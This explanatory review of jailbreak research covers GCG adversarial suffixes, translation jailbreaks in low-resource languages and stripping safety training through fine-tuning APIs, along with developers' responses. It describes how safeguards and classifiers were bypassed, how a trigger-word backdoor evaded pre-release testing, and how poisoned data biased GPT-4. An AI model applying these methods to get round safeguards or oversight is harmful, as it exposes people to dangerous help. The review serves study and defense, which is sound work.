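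But a safety classifier is a language model too, and an attacker can use GCG against it. Kolter's group did this to the first Llama Guard on the day Meta released it. They found a string that made it label a request for bomb-making instructions as safe, and the same string worked on everything else they tried. Kolter acknowledged that Meta had not claimed Llama Guard could withstand this. A classifier that reads only the reply is harder to attack this way, because the attacker has to get the main model to write the misleading string. The figures for Llama Guard 3 come from attacks that did not target the classifier, so they are probably optimistic.

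### Why suffixes transfer

In 2023 nobody knew why a string made for Vicuna affected PaLM 2. Kolter dismissed the idea that similar architectures explained it. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations might partly explain why the strings worked on OpenAI's models, but not why they worked on the others. He thought the most likely cause was that all these models had learned from much the same text, and that strings which look meaningless to people carry some real statistical signal in it. The search had also rediscovered a trick people already used by hand, asking the model to write the opposite afterwards, which suggests that at least some of the "gibberish" has a meaning.

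In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, including Kolter, studied models' activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes internally from each prompt. Earlier researchers had averaged the activations for many harmful prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones to get the *refusal direction*. Adding it to the activations for a harmless prompt made the model refuse, and subtracting it from those for a harmful prompt tended to make the model comply.

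Ball and colleagues measured how far each suffix moves a prompt back along this direction:

push = (activations without the suffix · refusal direction) − (activations with the suffix · refusal direction)

For example, if a harmful request scores 8 along the refusal direction and 3 with the suffix added, the push is 5. The researchers used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful prompts on each of four small open models. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 prompts, for a total of 990,000 combinations per model.

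Suffixes with a stronger push succeeded more often on all four models. Considered alone, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 4 on the toughest model, Llama 3.2, and by about 35 on Llama 2. Whether two prompts had similar meanings barely mattered. The researchers also rewrote GCG's loss to reward a stronger push, which raised the average success of its suffixes on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1%. The gain is small in absolute terms, but it is some evidence that the push causes the success.

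Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked fairly often on Qwen 2.5, which is easier to break, but suffixes made on Qwen rarely worked on Llama. If this holds more widely, suffixes that outsiders build on easily broken open models would rarely work on heavily defended chatbots. However, the largest of the four models had only 13 billion parameters, and outsiders can't measure a refusal direction in ChatGPT or Claude.

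### Tests on newer models

Recent tests of GCG suffixes on GPT-3.5 found very different success rates. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports 98%, while *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) found 15.5%, slightly below the 17% it found for GPT-4. Differences in the suffixes, the judge or the model version could each explain a gap like this. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) re-ran GCG on several open models and found that keyword judges greatly inflated the results for this attack too.

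Success rates on later models are lower and more consistent. With repeated tries, the suffixes in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* succeeded on 15% of requests with GPT-4o and 2% with Claude Sonnet 4. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used GCG for prompt injection, with suffixes made on a small Qwen model. These suffixes succeeded roughly 22% to 30% of the time on much larger Qwen models, but only 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suffixes copied from a small open model worked on most requests to GPT-3.5 in 2023, but they now mostly fail on leading chatbots.

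Attackers can still succeed some of the time by trying many suffixes. They can train a model to produce suffixes in bulk instead of searching for each one separately. *SALSA* (2026) compares two of these generators, both of which got past GPT-3.5's safeguards on at least 98% of requests within 100 tries. On GPT-4o, the older generator's success rate depended heavily on which open models had supplied its training examples, and it reached 22% in one setup.

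The reason newer models resist is less clear. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* found larger models harder to attack and suggests that their size makes the search more difficult. But size can't be the only reason. *AnchorRep* (2026) ran GCG directly on Llama-3-8B, a small model, using its gradients, and succeeded on only 5% of requests, against 77% for a Mistral model. The paper credits Meta's refusal training, which would mean that ordinary safety training can weaken even a white-box attack.

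However, the 5% comes from one search method with a fixed budget, and search methods are improving. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers had Claude design new search algorithms. The best one listed reached an average loss of 1.85 on the paper's test models, compared with 4.43 for GCG and 3.26 for GCG with carefully tuned settings. A lower loss makes the chosen opening more likely but doesn't guarantee a harmful answer.

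A low success rate for GCG is also weak evidence that a model resists other attacks. In the same group of tests where GCG succeeded 2% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4, an attack labelled "Adaptive" succeeded on about 12% of requests in a single try and on 44% when it could use all its tries.

Willison (2026) returned to the subject in June 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. He wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with the class of attacks in the 2023 paper, and pointed to the company's Constitutional Classifiers as relevant work. They are relevant, but a key focus of that work was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most of AdvBench covers other topics.

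Developers seem to have largely blocked the easy version of the attack, in which an outsider pastes in a string optimized on a different model. Nobody has shown that they have blocked optimized suffixes in general. Showing this would require a strong search using a flagship model's own gradients, with its classifiers included in the loss, and only the developers have the access to run it.

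## Jailbreaks in low-resource languages, from October 2023

In October 2023, three months after the suffix paper, Yong, Menghini and Bach of Brown University showed in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that an attacker could often get past GPT-4's refusals using only Google Translate. They translated harmful English requests into languages such as Zulu, sent them to GPT-4 without adding role-play or a suffix, and translated the replies back.

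Zulu is a low-resource language, meaning developers have little Zulu text to train on. GPT-4 had still learned enough Zulu to follow many requests, but its safety training apparently didn't extend to Zulu. Yong and colleagues attributed this to mismatched generalization, the explanation Wei and colleagues had given for Base64 jailbreaks. They showed that the attack worked but couldn't establish why, because they couldn't see OpenAI's training data.

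### The test on GPT-4

The researchers translated the 520 harmful instructions in the released version of AdvBench into 12 languages and sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at a temperature of zero. They labelled each reply by hand. They used *bypass* for replies that stayed on topic and either encouraged the harmful aim or gave at least one step towards it, and *reject* for replies that refused or claimed not to understand the language. They used *unclear* for nonsense and misunderstandings, such as taking a request for a hacking script to mean a stage play.

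| Language | Resources | Bypass | Reject | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | Low | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | Low | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | Low | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | Low | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | Medium | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Thai | Medium | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Hebrew | Medium | 7.1% | 91.9% | 1.0% |
| Ukrainian | Medium | 2.3% | 96.0% | 1.7% |
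| Hindi | High | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Arabic | High | 3.7% | 93.9% | 2.5% |
| Mandarin Chinese | High | 2.7% | 96.0% | 1.4% |
| Italian | High | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| English | High | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% |

The paper is best known for a success rate of 79%, the share of instructions for which at least one of the four low-resource translations produced a bypass. This rate applies to an attacker who tries all four languages, and it is higher than the rate for any single language. The same calculation gives 22% for the four medium-resource languages and 11% for the four high-resource languages other than English.

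If success in each low-resource language were independent of success in the others, the four rates in the table would combine to about 84%. The actual combined rate is close to that, which means that an instruction GPT-4 refused or misunderstood in Zulu often worked in Gaelic or Hmong. An attacker could also have tried many more languages, since Google's translation service covered 77 low-resource languages at the time and charged two cents per 1,000 characters.

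Yong and colleagues concluded that translation worked about as well as the best existing jailbreaks. This is roughly true for a single try, where AIM, the role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat, succeeded on 56% of the same instructions and Zulu on 53%. They also compared their 79% with the 47% that Zou and colleagues had reported for GCG suffixes on GPT-4. Both figures are for success within four tries, but the GCG result came from an older version of the model.

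The attack succeeds only if GPT-4 does not refuse and is proficient enough in the language to answer. GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong requests, but only about 30% of its other Hmong replies were harmful and on topic. It refused 45% of the Scots Gaelic requests, but about 79% of its other Gaelic replies were harmful and on topic. A judge that checked only for refusals would have given Hmong a success rate of over 95% and ranked it as the best attack of all. Nguyen and colleagues' keyword judge made this kind of error with translation attacks.

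The researchers shared their findings with OpenAI before publishing. They described the attack in full because they thought it was so simple that people intent on misusing GPT-4 would find it anyway.

### People who never meant to attack anything

A second paper, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), appeared the same month from a group based mainly at the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers pointed out that many people write to chatbots in Bengali or Swahili because those are their languages, and can get past the safeguards without trying. They therefore tested accidental bypasses separately from deliberate attacks.

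The researchers began with 15 harmful prompts, which they translated into 30 languages with Google Translate. On average, GPT-3.5 gave unsafe replies about 11% of the time in high-resource languages and 55% of the time in low-resource ones. Because the set was very small and OpenAI's testers had written its prompts to get around safeguards, the researchers then built a larger set called MultiJail. It has 315 English prompts, most of them from Anthropic's published safety testing, and native speakers translated all of them into nine other languages.

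Deng and colleagues sorted languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. They classed languages with more than 1% as high-resource (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese) and those with less than 0.1% as low-resource (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). Arabic, Korean and Thai fell in between. They translated the replies into English with Google Translate, then used GPT-4 to evaluate them. In the first test, GPT-4's evaluations had closely matched those of human judges.

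The researchers tested the accidental case by sending the translated prompts alone, and the deliberate case by putting AIM, in English, in front of each one.

| Prompts | GPT-3.5 unsafe replies | GPT-4 unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| High-resource languages, average | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Medium-resource languages, average | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Low-resource languages, average | 14.9% | 10.2% |
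| At least one language succeeds | 44.8% | 27.3% |
| English with AIM | 72.1% | 28.3% |
| Non-English with AIM, average | 80.9% | 40.7% |
| At least one language succeeds, with AIM | 99.4% | 79.1% |

GPT-4's 10.2% in low-resource languages is far below the 53% that Yong and colleagues found for Zulu, probably in large part because the studies chose different languages. Bengali appears in both, and GPT-4's rates for it nearly match, at 12.7% here and 13.3% in Yong and colleagues' test, despite different prompts and judges. They counted Bengali as medium-resource, so "low-resource" averages from different papers are not comparable. The 79.1% in the bottom row came from an attack that used AIM as well as a choice of languages, so it is unrelated to Yong and colleagues' 79%.

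The figure for Bengali is the most worrying for ordinary users. GPT-3.5 gave unsafe replies to 28.3% of the prompts in Bengali, which has about 285 million native speakers by the paper's count. The prompts were written to be harmful, so ordinary conversations in Bengali would go wrong far less often. But a person in distress might well ask one of the paper's example questions, about hiding self-harm, in their own language. GPT-3.5 handled that question safely in English and Chinese but unsafely in Thai and Swahili.

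With AIM, the share of unsafe replies depended much less on how much training text a language had, perhaps because the role-play instructions had already overridden most of the model's safeguards. When the researchers translated AIM too, rather than leaving it in English, GPT-3.5's average share of unsafe replies fell from 80.9% to 58.7%, with the largest drops in low-resource languages. They guess that the model no longer fully understood the instructions, so its poor command of the language hindered the attack, as it had with Hmong.

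### Safety training in more languages

Deng and colleagues proposed a method, which they called Self-Defence, for teaching a model to refuse unsafe requests in more languages without paying human translators. A developer starts with a few English examples, some showing unsafe requests with safe replies and some showing ordinary requests with helpful ones. The model writes more examples like these and translates them all into each target language. The developer then trains the model on the results.

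The researchers tried this on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They used 50 English examples, 30% of them about unsafe requests, and translated them into the nine other languages for a total of 500. The share of unsafe replies fell from 10.2% to 4.0% for the plain prompts, and from 80.9% to 60.0% when AIM was added.

The first result is impressive for so little data, but it covers only the nine languages that the researchers had trained on, so a developer can't tell from it whether Zulu or Hmong would have become safer too. The second result is poor, since an attacker who adds a known role-play prompt still succeeds more than half the time. The training also made the model less useful. Accuracy on two general tests fell as the researchers raised the share of unsafe examples. They suspected that the cause was curt training examples, most of which gave only a brief reason for refusing.

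Other evidence from the time supports training directly in each language. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, SeaLLM-v2, an open model built for Southeast Asian languages, did better in those languages than either OpenAI model. *All Languages Matter* (2023), which tested four widely used models, found that English safety training only partly carried over to other languages.

### The Scots Gaelic re-test

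The main criticism of the Brown study came from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), who had been excited by it. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, they tried to reproduce the study's most alarming example, in which GPT-4 seemed to start explaining in Scots Gaelic how to make a bomb from household materials. The Brown paper had printed only the opening of that reply.

Souly and colleagues sent the same Gaelic request to the same version of GPT-4 and collected three complete replies. All three began much like the published one, but the instructions that followed were only to plan the device, gather materials, put them together and test the result, with no real information about explosives. An older version of GPT-4 gave similar replies. The researchers called the Gaelic attack's outputs "generally vacuous or incoherent".

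Bowen, Emmons and colleagues (2024) described the Gaelic attack as only partially successful at best in *How to evaluate jailbreak methods*. They proposed, as a general explanation, that the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tend to make a model's answers worse. To test this, they ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, an open model whose makers had removed its safety training. Dolphin would answer without a jailbreak, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that most often got safety-trained models to reply also tended to worsen Dolphin's answers the most.

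Yong and colleagues had similarly noted that AIM's replies were more detailed than the translated ones. They suspected this was because GPT-4 wrote better in English.

The criticism is fair, but it goes too far in one respect. Souly and colleagues list the Brown study among those that count any reply without an explicit refusal as a success, but the Brown team labelled useless replies "unclear", including about two-thirds of the replies in Hmong and Guarani. The problem is that the team counted a reply as a bypass if it gave just one relevant step or encouragement. By that rule, the three vague replies about explosives might well count as successes, even though they would help nobody build anything.

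Some of the requests were also poor tests. In one bypass that the Brown team printed, the request was for a tool to evade government censorship, and GPT-4 answered in Zulu that a VPN does this, which is not dangerous information. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among AdvBench's 520, so the set is less varied than its size suggests.

The 79% is therefore best read as how often GPT-4 went along with a request when an attacker could try it in four languages. The share of requests that produced useful help was probably much lower, but the re-test can't show how much lower, because its detailed evidence is three replies to one request in one language.

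The evidence that GPT-4 failed to refuse is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on the quality of the answers. GPT-4 rejected 99% of the requests in English but only 17% of the same requests in Zulu. Its clumsy Gaelic limited the harm in 2023, but if developers did nothing, a later model that wrote Gaelic well would be more dangerous because its answers would be much better.

### OpenAI's response

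ITPro's *Jailbreaking ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI had not answered a request for comment by publication. A reporter for another technology site asked ChatGPT for bomb-making instructions in Gaelic and got a refusal. BGR's *ChatGPT 'Hack' That Used Uncommon Languages To Get Banned Info* took this as a sign that OpenAI had fixed the problem. One refusal is very weak evidence of a fix. The GPT-4 that Yong and colleagues tested had refused 45% of Gaelic requests before they told OpenAI about their findings, so the reporter had a good chance of seeing a refusal even if nothing had changed.

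Better evidence of a broader change came in September 2024, when OpenAI announced a new safety classifier in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). The classifier is built on GPT-4o, and other companies can use it to check text and images in their products. OpenAI described it as more accurate than the previous one, especially in languages other than English.

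According to a post of the same title on OpenAI's developer forum, the new classifier scored 42% better than its predecessors on internal evaluations and improved in 98% of the languages tested. It also performed better in Spanish, German, Italian and Chinese than the old one had in English, according to the post. The post lists large gains in Khmer, Swati, Telugu, Bengali and Marathi. That list includes Bengali, a weak point in both 2023 studies, but none of the Brown team's four low-resource languages.

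Souly and colleagues had compared the earlier moderation tool with human raters on a scale from 0 to 1. On replies that people considered at least partly harmful, its scores were off by 0.76 on average, so it was missing most of the harm. Besides improving language coverage, the new classifier added a category for advice on committing crimes and other wrongdoing, which many AdvBench requests ask for. That addition may have helped as much against translated jailbreaks as the language improvement did.

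A classifier that works across many languages is meant as a class-level defense, because it doesn't depend on anyone having reported a particular prompt or language. How well it stops translation attacks is less clear. The 42% comes from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* adds results on public collections of undesirable content, but these measure whether the classifier recognizes harmful text, not how often someone can get a harmful answer from a chatbot by asking in Zulu. The Moderation API also protects only products whose makers choose to use it.

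The release came almost a year after the two papers, so the timing is weak evidence that they prompted it. OpenAI had received the Brown team's findings in advance, but it also had a commercial reason to want moderation that worked in its customers' languages.

### How much of the gap remains

Yong returned to the subject in 2025 with *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, a survey written with Beyza Ermis and others. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review that focuses on African and other low-resource languages, the survey covered nearly 300 publications and found a persistent and growing gap between languages in safety research. This gap in research need not match the gap in how chatbots behave, since a developer can train a model in Zulu without publishing anything about it.

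The 2026 review cites work from the same year by Banerjee and colleagues, which found that models' safeguards still weaken sharply in low-resource languages and in messages that mix languages. Many bilingual people write such messages every day, so they can still bypass safeguards by accident, as Deng and colleagues described. The review also criticizes earlier overviews for not bringing together explanations of why safety training fails to carry over between languages, a question Yong and colleagues left open in 2023.

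*MPO* (2025) gives some idea of what happens inside a model. The researchers translated 100 safety-related examples, each pairing a better reply with a worse one, into several languages. They then measured the *reward gap*, which is roughly how much more strongly a model favours the better reply. On small open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, the gap was much narrower in lower-resource languages, so the safe answer had less of an advantage. These models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the finding may not apply to the much larger models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

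The remaining gap is hard to measure for the same reason that the Gaelic result was hard to interpret. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues that tests in languages a model barely knows often confuse bad grammar with unsafe behaviour, which can make the model look more dangerous than it is. It also argues that most tests count only refusals, so they miss replies in which the model quietly accepts a dangerous premise, and this can make the model look safer than it is.

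Nguyen and colleagues' translation attacks on small open models mostly failed once a judge checked the quality of the replies. Today's flagship chatbots work in far more languages, and work better in them, so neither that result nor the 79% success rate against GPT-4 is a good guide to how they would respond. Repeating the Brown test on current models would be much more informative, particularly if speakers of Zulu, Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani read the complete replies and judged whether they were useful.

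## Removing safety training through fine-tuning APIs, from October 2023

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, they report training the model on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. It then gave harmful answers to 88.8% of their test requests, up from 1.8%, with no need for a suffix or a translation. Deng and colleagues used the same service that month to make GPT-3.5 safer in nine languages.

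### How the service works

OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo on August 22, 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks* (2023). A customer uploads a file of example conversations, each with a system prompt, a user's message and the answer the customer wants. OpenAI trains a copy of the model on the file and lets the customer use the result, but keeps the weights. A business might do this to make the model always reply in German or match its brand's tone. OpenAI later reported that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models this way.

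Training changes the model's weights to reduce

loss = −(sum over the examples of log p(wanted answer | system prompt, user's message)).

In fine-tuning, a program computes how each weight affects the loss on a batch of examples, then changes all the weights slightly to lower it. Each such change is a gradient step, and one pass through the whole file is an epoch. GCG minimizes almost the same loss, but it does so by searching for a suffix and doesn't change the weights.

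OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, gives a training price of $0.008 per 1,000 tokens. At that price, 20 cents bought 25,000 tokens of training, enough for five passes through ten 500-token examples.

### Harmful, obedient and ordinary training data

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest chat version of Meta's Llama 2 on each of three kinds of training data. Their test had 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. Each model answered each instruction once, at a temperature of zero. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share of replies that scored 5.

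| Training data | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary requests) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary requests) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each training dataset had its own system prompt, which the researchers also used in the tests before and after training.

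The harmful examples paired dangerous requests with answers that complied. None of these requests appeared in the test, so the models had learned to comply in general. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on ten examples for five epochs took only five gradient steps.

The identity-shifting examples contained nothing harmful. In ten handwritten conversations, the model took a new name, described itself as completely obedient and carried out innocent requests, such as writing something funny about cats, beginning each answer with the same agreeable words. This is essentially a role-play jailbreak moved into the training data. The same role-play did not work on GPT-3.5 when it appeared only in the prompt, so the model's starting rate was zero. The rate was only 7.3% after three epochs, but it reached 87.3% after ten.

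Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions and answers that an honest customer might use. Fine-tuning on either for a single epoch made both models noticeably less safe. Llama 2 generally lost more of its safety when the researchers trained it more aggressively than Meta recommends, with larger weight changes and smaller batches. They suggested that the models were forgetting their safety training, or that learning to be more helpful conflicted with it.

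Qi and colleagues didn't measure how much real harm the answers could do, which they acknowledged would take experts in each field. But they found that the fine-tuned models still wrote well and performed well on harmless tasks, so the empty answers that weakened the Gaelic result are less of a concern here.

### Why a few gradient steps are enough

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers, and called this *shallow safety alignment*.

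Suppose a chatbot is meant to keep a novel's ending secret. Safety training has cut the chance that it begins its reply agreeably to 1%, but when it does begin that way, it still reveals the ending 98% of the time. Overall, it reveals the ending about 1% of the time and looks safe. If fine-tuning raises the chance of an agreeable opening to 90%, the chatbot reveals the ending 88% of the time, even though its behavior after the opening hasn't changed.

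Fine-tuning also mainly changes the opening of the answer. In this invented case, the loss is −log 0.01, or 4.6, on the opening and only 0.02 on the rest, so nearly all of the loss driving the weight updates comes from the part of the answer that safety training changed.

The researchers found several signs of this in small versions of Llama 2 and Google's open model Gemma. The Llama 2 chat model began its replies to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers added "I apologize, but I cannot" to the start of answers from the version of Llama 2 without safety training, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model trained only to predict text tends to continue such an opening as a refusal, so developers can make it look safe by teaching it little more than the opening.

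They also compared each chat model with its untrained counterpart, token by token, as both read the same harmful answers. They used KL divergence, which measures how differently two models predict the next token:

KL = sum over possible tokens of p(chat model) × log(p(chat model) / p(untrained model)).

The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Fine-tuning the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples also changed its predictions most at the start of the answer. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

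A better test of the explanation is to protect the opening and see whether safety survives. The researchers changed the training method so that each token in a customer's examples had less influence once the model had become much more likely to produce it than before. The weight on a token works out as

weight = 2 / (1 + (p now / p originally)^β),

where β sets how strict the limit is. Suppose fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely as it was. With β at 2, the setting for the second to fifth tokens, the weight falls from 1 to about 0.02, so training nearly stops pushing on that token. With β at 0.1, the setting after the fifth token, it falls only to about 0.89.

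This limit kept the attack's success rate against Llama 2 at 4.6% after training on harmful examples, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. For the identity-shifting data, the figures were 8.1% and 79.5%. The models still learned harmless tasks nearly as well in most cases, although Llama 2's accuracy on school mathematics was 37.4% with the limit and 41.7% without it. The results are good evidence that the opening of a response matters, but they don't show that the limit would stop determined attackers, since nobody had designed the training data to get around it. Qi and colleagues suggested the method for services such as OpenAI's, where the provider controls the training.

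They also tried to make safety training deeper. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on answers that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, to teach it to recover from a bad start. The success rate of attacks that supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. GCG's success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%, which fits its reliance on getting the model to start by agreeing. Fine-tuning on harmful data still undid the deeper safety training, though less thoroughly in several cases.

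In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) made random changes of increasing size to the weights of four small open models. Small changes left the models as safe as before, but past a certain point safety collapsed almost at once, while general ability declined gradually. They called the safe region around the original weights a *safety basin*. Harmful fine-tuning moves a model out of the basin, which helps explain how it can lose its refusals and remain competent. The researchers measured safety only by searching for refusal phrases, although they checked that the unsafe models still wrote fluently.

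All of this direct evidence comes from open models far smaller than today's leading models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallowness as a known property of current models, but cites the 2024 paper as support. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat these measurements on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the explanation is consistent with the attacks on those models but unproven for them.

### GPT-4 and harmless-looking data

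Researchers soon tried the attack on GPT-4. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, did so in November 2023 as part of a red-teaming project with OpenAI, in which they deliberately looked for ways to break the model. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method of refusal training.)

The researchers had an open Llama 2 model without safeguards answer harmful prompts, then removed the harmless answers by hand, which left 340 examples. After training on them, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 94.9% of 59 test prompts, up from 6.8%. One of the researchers labelled the answers without knowing which model had written them. The 6.8% represents four prompts, one of which asked for tax advice, so the real starting rate was probably lower.

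GPT-4 lost little of its ability, with its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falling from 82.0% to 81.3%. The researchers estimated that an outsider could repeat the process for under $245, most of it for writing prompts and preparing examples. The result is worrying because examples from a weaker model were enough to make GPT-4 willing to share dangerous knowledge it already had. The fine-tuned model also answered ten of 16 more difficult prompts directly, and the other six after a few turns of preparation.

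In December, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) reported a broader test of the features OpenAI had recently added to GPT-4's API. The researchers found that OpenAI's filter refused openly harmful data for GPT-4 but accepted the same data for GPT-3.5. They then tried harmless data. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that received the most harmful score from a GPT-4 judge.

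| Training data | Examples | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8% | 63.7% |
| Harmful answers | 10 | Filter refused it | 89.6% |
| Harmful answers | 100 | Filter refused it | 91.9% |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 1.3% | 87.1% |
| Safe answers to provocative questions | 100 | 71.2% | 78.5% |
| Passages from books | 10,000 | 34.4% | 54.8% |
| Passages from books, then Alpaca | 11,000 | 80.8% | 90.0% |

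These rates cannot be compared with those from October because each test request also included the beginning of a compliant answer. That addition alone raised GPT-3.5's rate to 63.7%. It had little effect on the original GPT-4, so the GPT-4 column is more informative.

The last row shows that GPT-4's rate was only 3.5% when the researchers sent the requests without the trick. A provider that tested the fine-tuned model with plain requests might well have approved it as safe.

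Fine-tuning on Alpaca alone barely affected GPT-4's safety training, although it had clearly damaged GPT-3.5's in the October study. Fine-tuning on the 100 safe answers had a much larger effect. These were direct answers to offensive or loaded questions, so they may have taught GPT-4 to answer such questions instead of declining. Whether harmless data weakens a model's safety training evidently depends on both the data and the model.

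The researchers hid 15 hostile answers about Hillary Clinton among 2,269 harmless examples, and the dataset passed the filter. GPT-4's share of negative answers to 20 questions about her rose from 5% to 30%, and with 30 hostile examples it reached 100%. This experiment is the basis for the abstract's broader claim that 15 harmful examples can remove GPT-4's core safeguards. If an honest business trains a model on its users' conversations, a few users could bias the model in the same way without anyone noticing.

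Pelrine and colleagues also tested Assistants, an OpenAI product that let GPT-4 call outside software and read uploaded documents. It ran whatever functions a user asked for and followed instructions hidden in the documents. The added API features had created new ways to attack GPT-4, even though its weights had not changed.

### What OpenAI screened before and after the papers

OpenAI moderated fine-tuning data from the first day, automatically screening customers' examples before training, so these papers did not prompt the practice. The announcement of August 22, 2023 says that OpenAI checks training data with its Moderation API and a second system powered by GPT-4, to preserve the model's safety features.

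OpenAI's screening flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples in the October study. Qi and colleagues then checked the same examples with other tools. OpenAI's public Moderation API flagged 17 of the requests and 21 of the answers, while the researchers' own GPT-4 judge gave all 100 examples its highest harmfulness score. OpenAI could have caught this data with a model it already had. The researchers guessed that OpenAI had set its filter to flag data cautiously, presumably to avoid turning away honest customers. None of the tools they tried flagged the identity-shifting data.

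They told OpenAI about the results before publishing and warned readers that new safeguards might follow. The first change on record appears in the November paper. After Zhan and colleagues reported their attack, OpenAI introduced what they called "a set of mitigations", including a filter for some harmful prompts, but the researchers' training examples still passed the filter. By the December paper, OpenAI's filter blocked the same dataset. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI tightened the screening in between.

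This is fairly strong evidence that an outside report led to a change, because the researchers directly connect the two, though OpenAI published no matching account. Besides the one published file, the new filter rejected openly harmful GPT-4 training data from other sources, including two datasets that earlier researchers had used to make GPT-3.5 and the older GPT-2 reveal email addresses. But in the December tests, the API still accepted openly harmful examples for GPT-3.5, the model in the October report. Harmless-looking data got through for both models, and attackers later built training sets to exploit that weakness.

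Qi and colleagues had suggested two further safeguards. A provider could mix its own safety examples into every customer's data. When the researchers added 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. The provider could also test each finished model before releasing it. To show the limits of such testing, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 to comply with harmful requests only when they ended with three made-up words. It gave harmful answers to 4.2% of test requests without the words and 63.3% of those with them.

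At some point, OpenAI began testing models after fine-tuning. *Safety checks*, a guide for customers that was online in June 2026, says the company runs these tests on all fine-tuned models, so they cover even models trained on data that looks harmless. The guide doesn't give a starting date or connect the tests to the 2023 papers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that a model based on GPT-4.1 mini, which dates from April 2025, had failed the tests.

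The guide also describes rules for using GPT-5 and later models. OpenAI classifies customers' requests by risk. If an organization keeps sending high-risk requests, it gets errors and a warning, then loses access, usually after seven days. This enforcement currently focuses on biology and chemistry. It applies to requests, not training files, so it is at most a secondary defense against the attacks of 2023.

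Researchers have since looked for ways to check the data and the finished model together. In *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025), Egler, Schulman and Carlini built an AI agent that examines the training data and the model before and after training, then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score. They tested it on eight strong attacks.

### The cost to honest customers

Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, also checks both the training data and the trained model. If it finds harmful content above a set severity in the data, the job fails, and the customer gets a list of the categories involved and pays nothing. If the data passes, Microsoft tests the trained model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

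OpenAI's customers have complained of getting less explanation. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another thread on the developer forum, one customer said OpenAI had rejected clean, policy-compliant data as an "unsafe training file" without saying what was wrong. Another objected to having spent time and money on a dataset that OpenAI blocked a month later. Nobody outside the company can check these complaints, and they don't show how often such rejections happen. A detailed explanation would also help attackers adjust their data, so some vagueness is probably deliberate.

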